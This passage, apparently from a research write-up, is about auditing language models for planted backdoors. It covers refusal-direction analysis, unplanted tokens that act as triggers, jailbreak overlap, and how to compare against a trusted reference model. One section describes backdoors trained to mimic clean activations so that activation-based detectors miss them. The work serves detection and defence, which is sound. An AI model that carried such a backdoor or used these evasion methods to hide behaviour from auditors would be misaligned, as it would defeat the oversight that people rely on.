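The third control is a set of random directions with the same length and steering strength as the candidate. *The Rogue Scalpel* found that steering in a random direction can raise a model's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%. The auditor must also try as many random directions as candidates. Suppose random directions cause the payload on 10% of prompts and the auditor tests each candidate on 100 prompts. The standard deviation of each candidate's measured rate is then √(0.1 × 0.9/100), or 3 percentage points. The weight-difference method gives 1,160 candidates for a 32-layer model. If all of them were useless, the best would still reach about 20%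 by luck. Retesting the best candidate on new prompts removes most of this bias.

Ablation controls should change activations by as much as ablating the candidate direction does, as with the random-difference baseline. In 4,096 dimensions, the component of an activation along a random direction is typically 1/64 of its length, so ablating a random direction from an activation of length 64 removes only about one unit. If ablating the candidate removes ten units, the auditor should subtract ten units along each random direction.

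### Evidence from about 800 backdoored models

Hughes and colleagues' backdoored models range from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their payloads make them comply with harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, write in a very negative tone, or criticise one named person. In a forum post on the work, they asked whether backdoor training changes the refusal direction, which is the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones. For most of the six base models, the length of this vector at each layer was almost the same in the backdoored versions as in a clean fine-tune. For the others, the vector was slightly shorter in the middle layers of the backdoored versions, but the difference was too small to be useful for detecting backdoors.

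The formula suggests why. If the prompts don't contain the trigger, the gate is shut and v doesn't enter either average. Subtracting one average from the other also cancels the constant shift s. The refusal direction would keep its length even if the trigger worked by suppressing refusal, so we can't learn how the backdoor works once it fires by measuring that length on ordinary prompts.

Knowing the payload's direction did not reveal the trigger either. Hughes and colleagues searched for text that reduced the model's activation along the refusal direction. This found more effective jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's refusals without any planted trigger) than a standard search did, but it never recovered the trigger. An abstract of the work, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, reports that backdoor-related vectors consistently differ from those behind the same bad behaviour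 without a trigger. This fits the distinction between decision and payload directions. The difference may not hold for every backdoor, since Kim and colleagues found that the trigger contrast largely measured refusal when the payload was itself a refusal.

#### Triggers that nobody planted

Another test covered about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, on roughly 150 prompts per model. The real trigger had the highest success rate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and ranked in the top three in 17. But many other tokens worked too. In Llama 3.1 8B with a backdoor that suppresses refusal, the median non-trigger token succeeded 53% of the time. In Qwen3 4B, the real trigger ranked only 345th. When the trigger was a set of phrases referring to Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama worked up to 97% of the time.

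A string that produces the payload may therefore be a jailbreak rather than the planted trigger, in which case a contrast computed from it would give the wrong direction. Testing the string on the reference model helps but isn't conclusive. Backdoor training also made these models more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks, so a string that works only on the suspect model may still not be the planted trigger.

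Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly refusal depends on the weights that compute it. Planted triggers tended to weaken this dependence more than jailbreaks did. Combining the measure with the refusal direction identified the planted trigger 42% of the time, while their searches by prompt optimisation never found it. However, the list of candidates already included the real trigger, which is a fair assumption for a single token but not for a secret phrase.

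#### Backdoors that imitate clean activations

Hughes and colleagues trained some further backdoors with an added objective of keeping the backdoored model's activations on ordinary inputs close to a clean model's. Some of these backdoors still worked well in small and medium-sized models, but others did not work, and in one larger model the training badly damaged general ability. They measured how well the backdoors worked but did not test whether the backdoors escaped detection.

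*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) separated triggered from normal inputs almost perfectly in a language model designed to evade activation-based detectors. This is reassuring for monitoring, but the method needed inputs that contained the trigger. If an attacker may have trained the suspect model to evade such detectors, finding no difference on ordinary text is even weaker evidence that the model is clean. The ablation test with a working trigger remains useful because the trigger still has to change the output somehow.

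### Whether the auditor must know the payload

In the forum post, Hughes and colleagues claim that defending against a good backdoor, meaning one that leaves the model's abilities and ordinary behaviour intact, is impossible unless the defender knows the attacker's objective. They argue that every model already contains countless behaviours that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:", so a search for any conditional behaviour will raise many false alarms. They add that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears.

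Hughes and colleagues assume in their argument about false alarms that the defender has no trusted reference. Having one greatly weakens the argument. The suspect model's parent also answers in Spanish when asked, so that behaviour cancels in the comparison, and only the conditional behaviours that fine-tuning changed remain. The auditor can then judge whether those are malicious.

The claim that a backdoor leaves no trace is harder to defend. Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered triggers from text that the suspect model had memorised, without being told the trigger or the payload. Activation-matched fine-tuning, described in *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to*, ranks suspicious prompts without a named payload, and the backdoored model's weights differ from the clean checkpoint's whether or not the trigger appears. Even Hughes and colleagues' own models showed signs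 of tampering, including changes of up to about 10 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. If they replied that these were not good backdoors, and defined a good backdoor as one that leaves no trace, their claim couldn't be tested.

Methods that don't assume a payload also have limits. Bullwinkel's scanner needs a trigger with fixed wording. When Qin and colleagues tried to find steering vectors without specifying the payload, the vectors only sometimes produced it, and the methods failed even on the fruit backdoor.

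Knowing the objective matters most when the auditor scores the checks. An auditor who suspects insecure code can run a security scanner on every steered answer, while one with no suspicion has to read the answers and may miss a subtle flaw. A practical compromise is to generate candidates without assuming a payload, then score each one against a list of the most harmful behaviours. Reading a sample of the steered answers also gives the auditor some chance of noticing a payload that isn't on the list.
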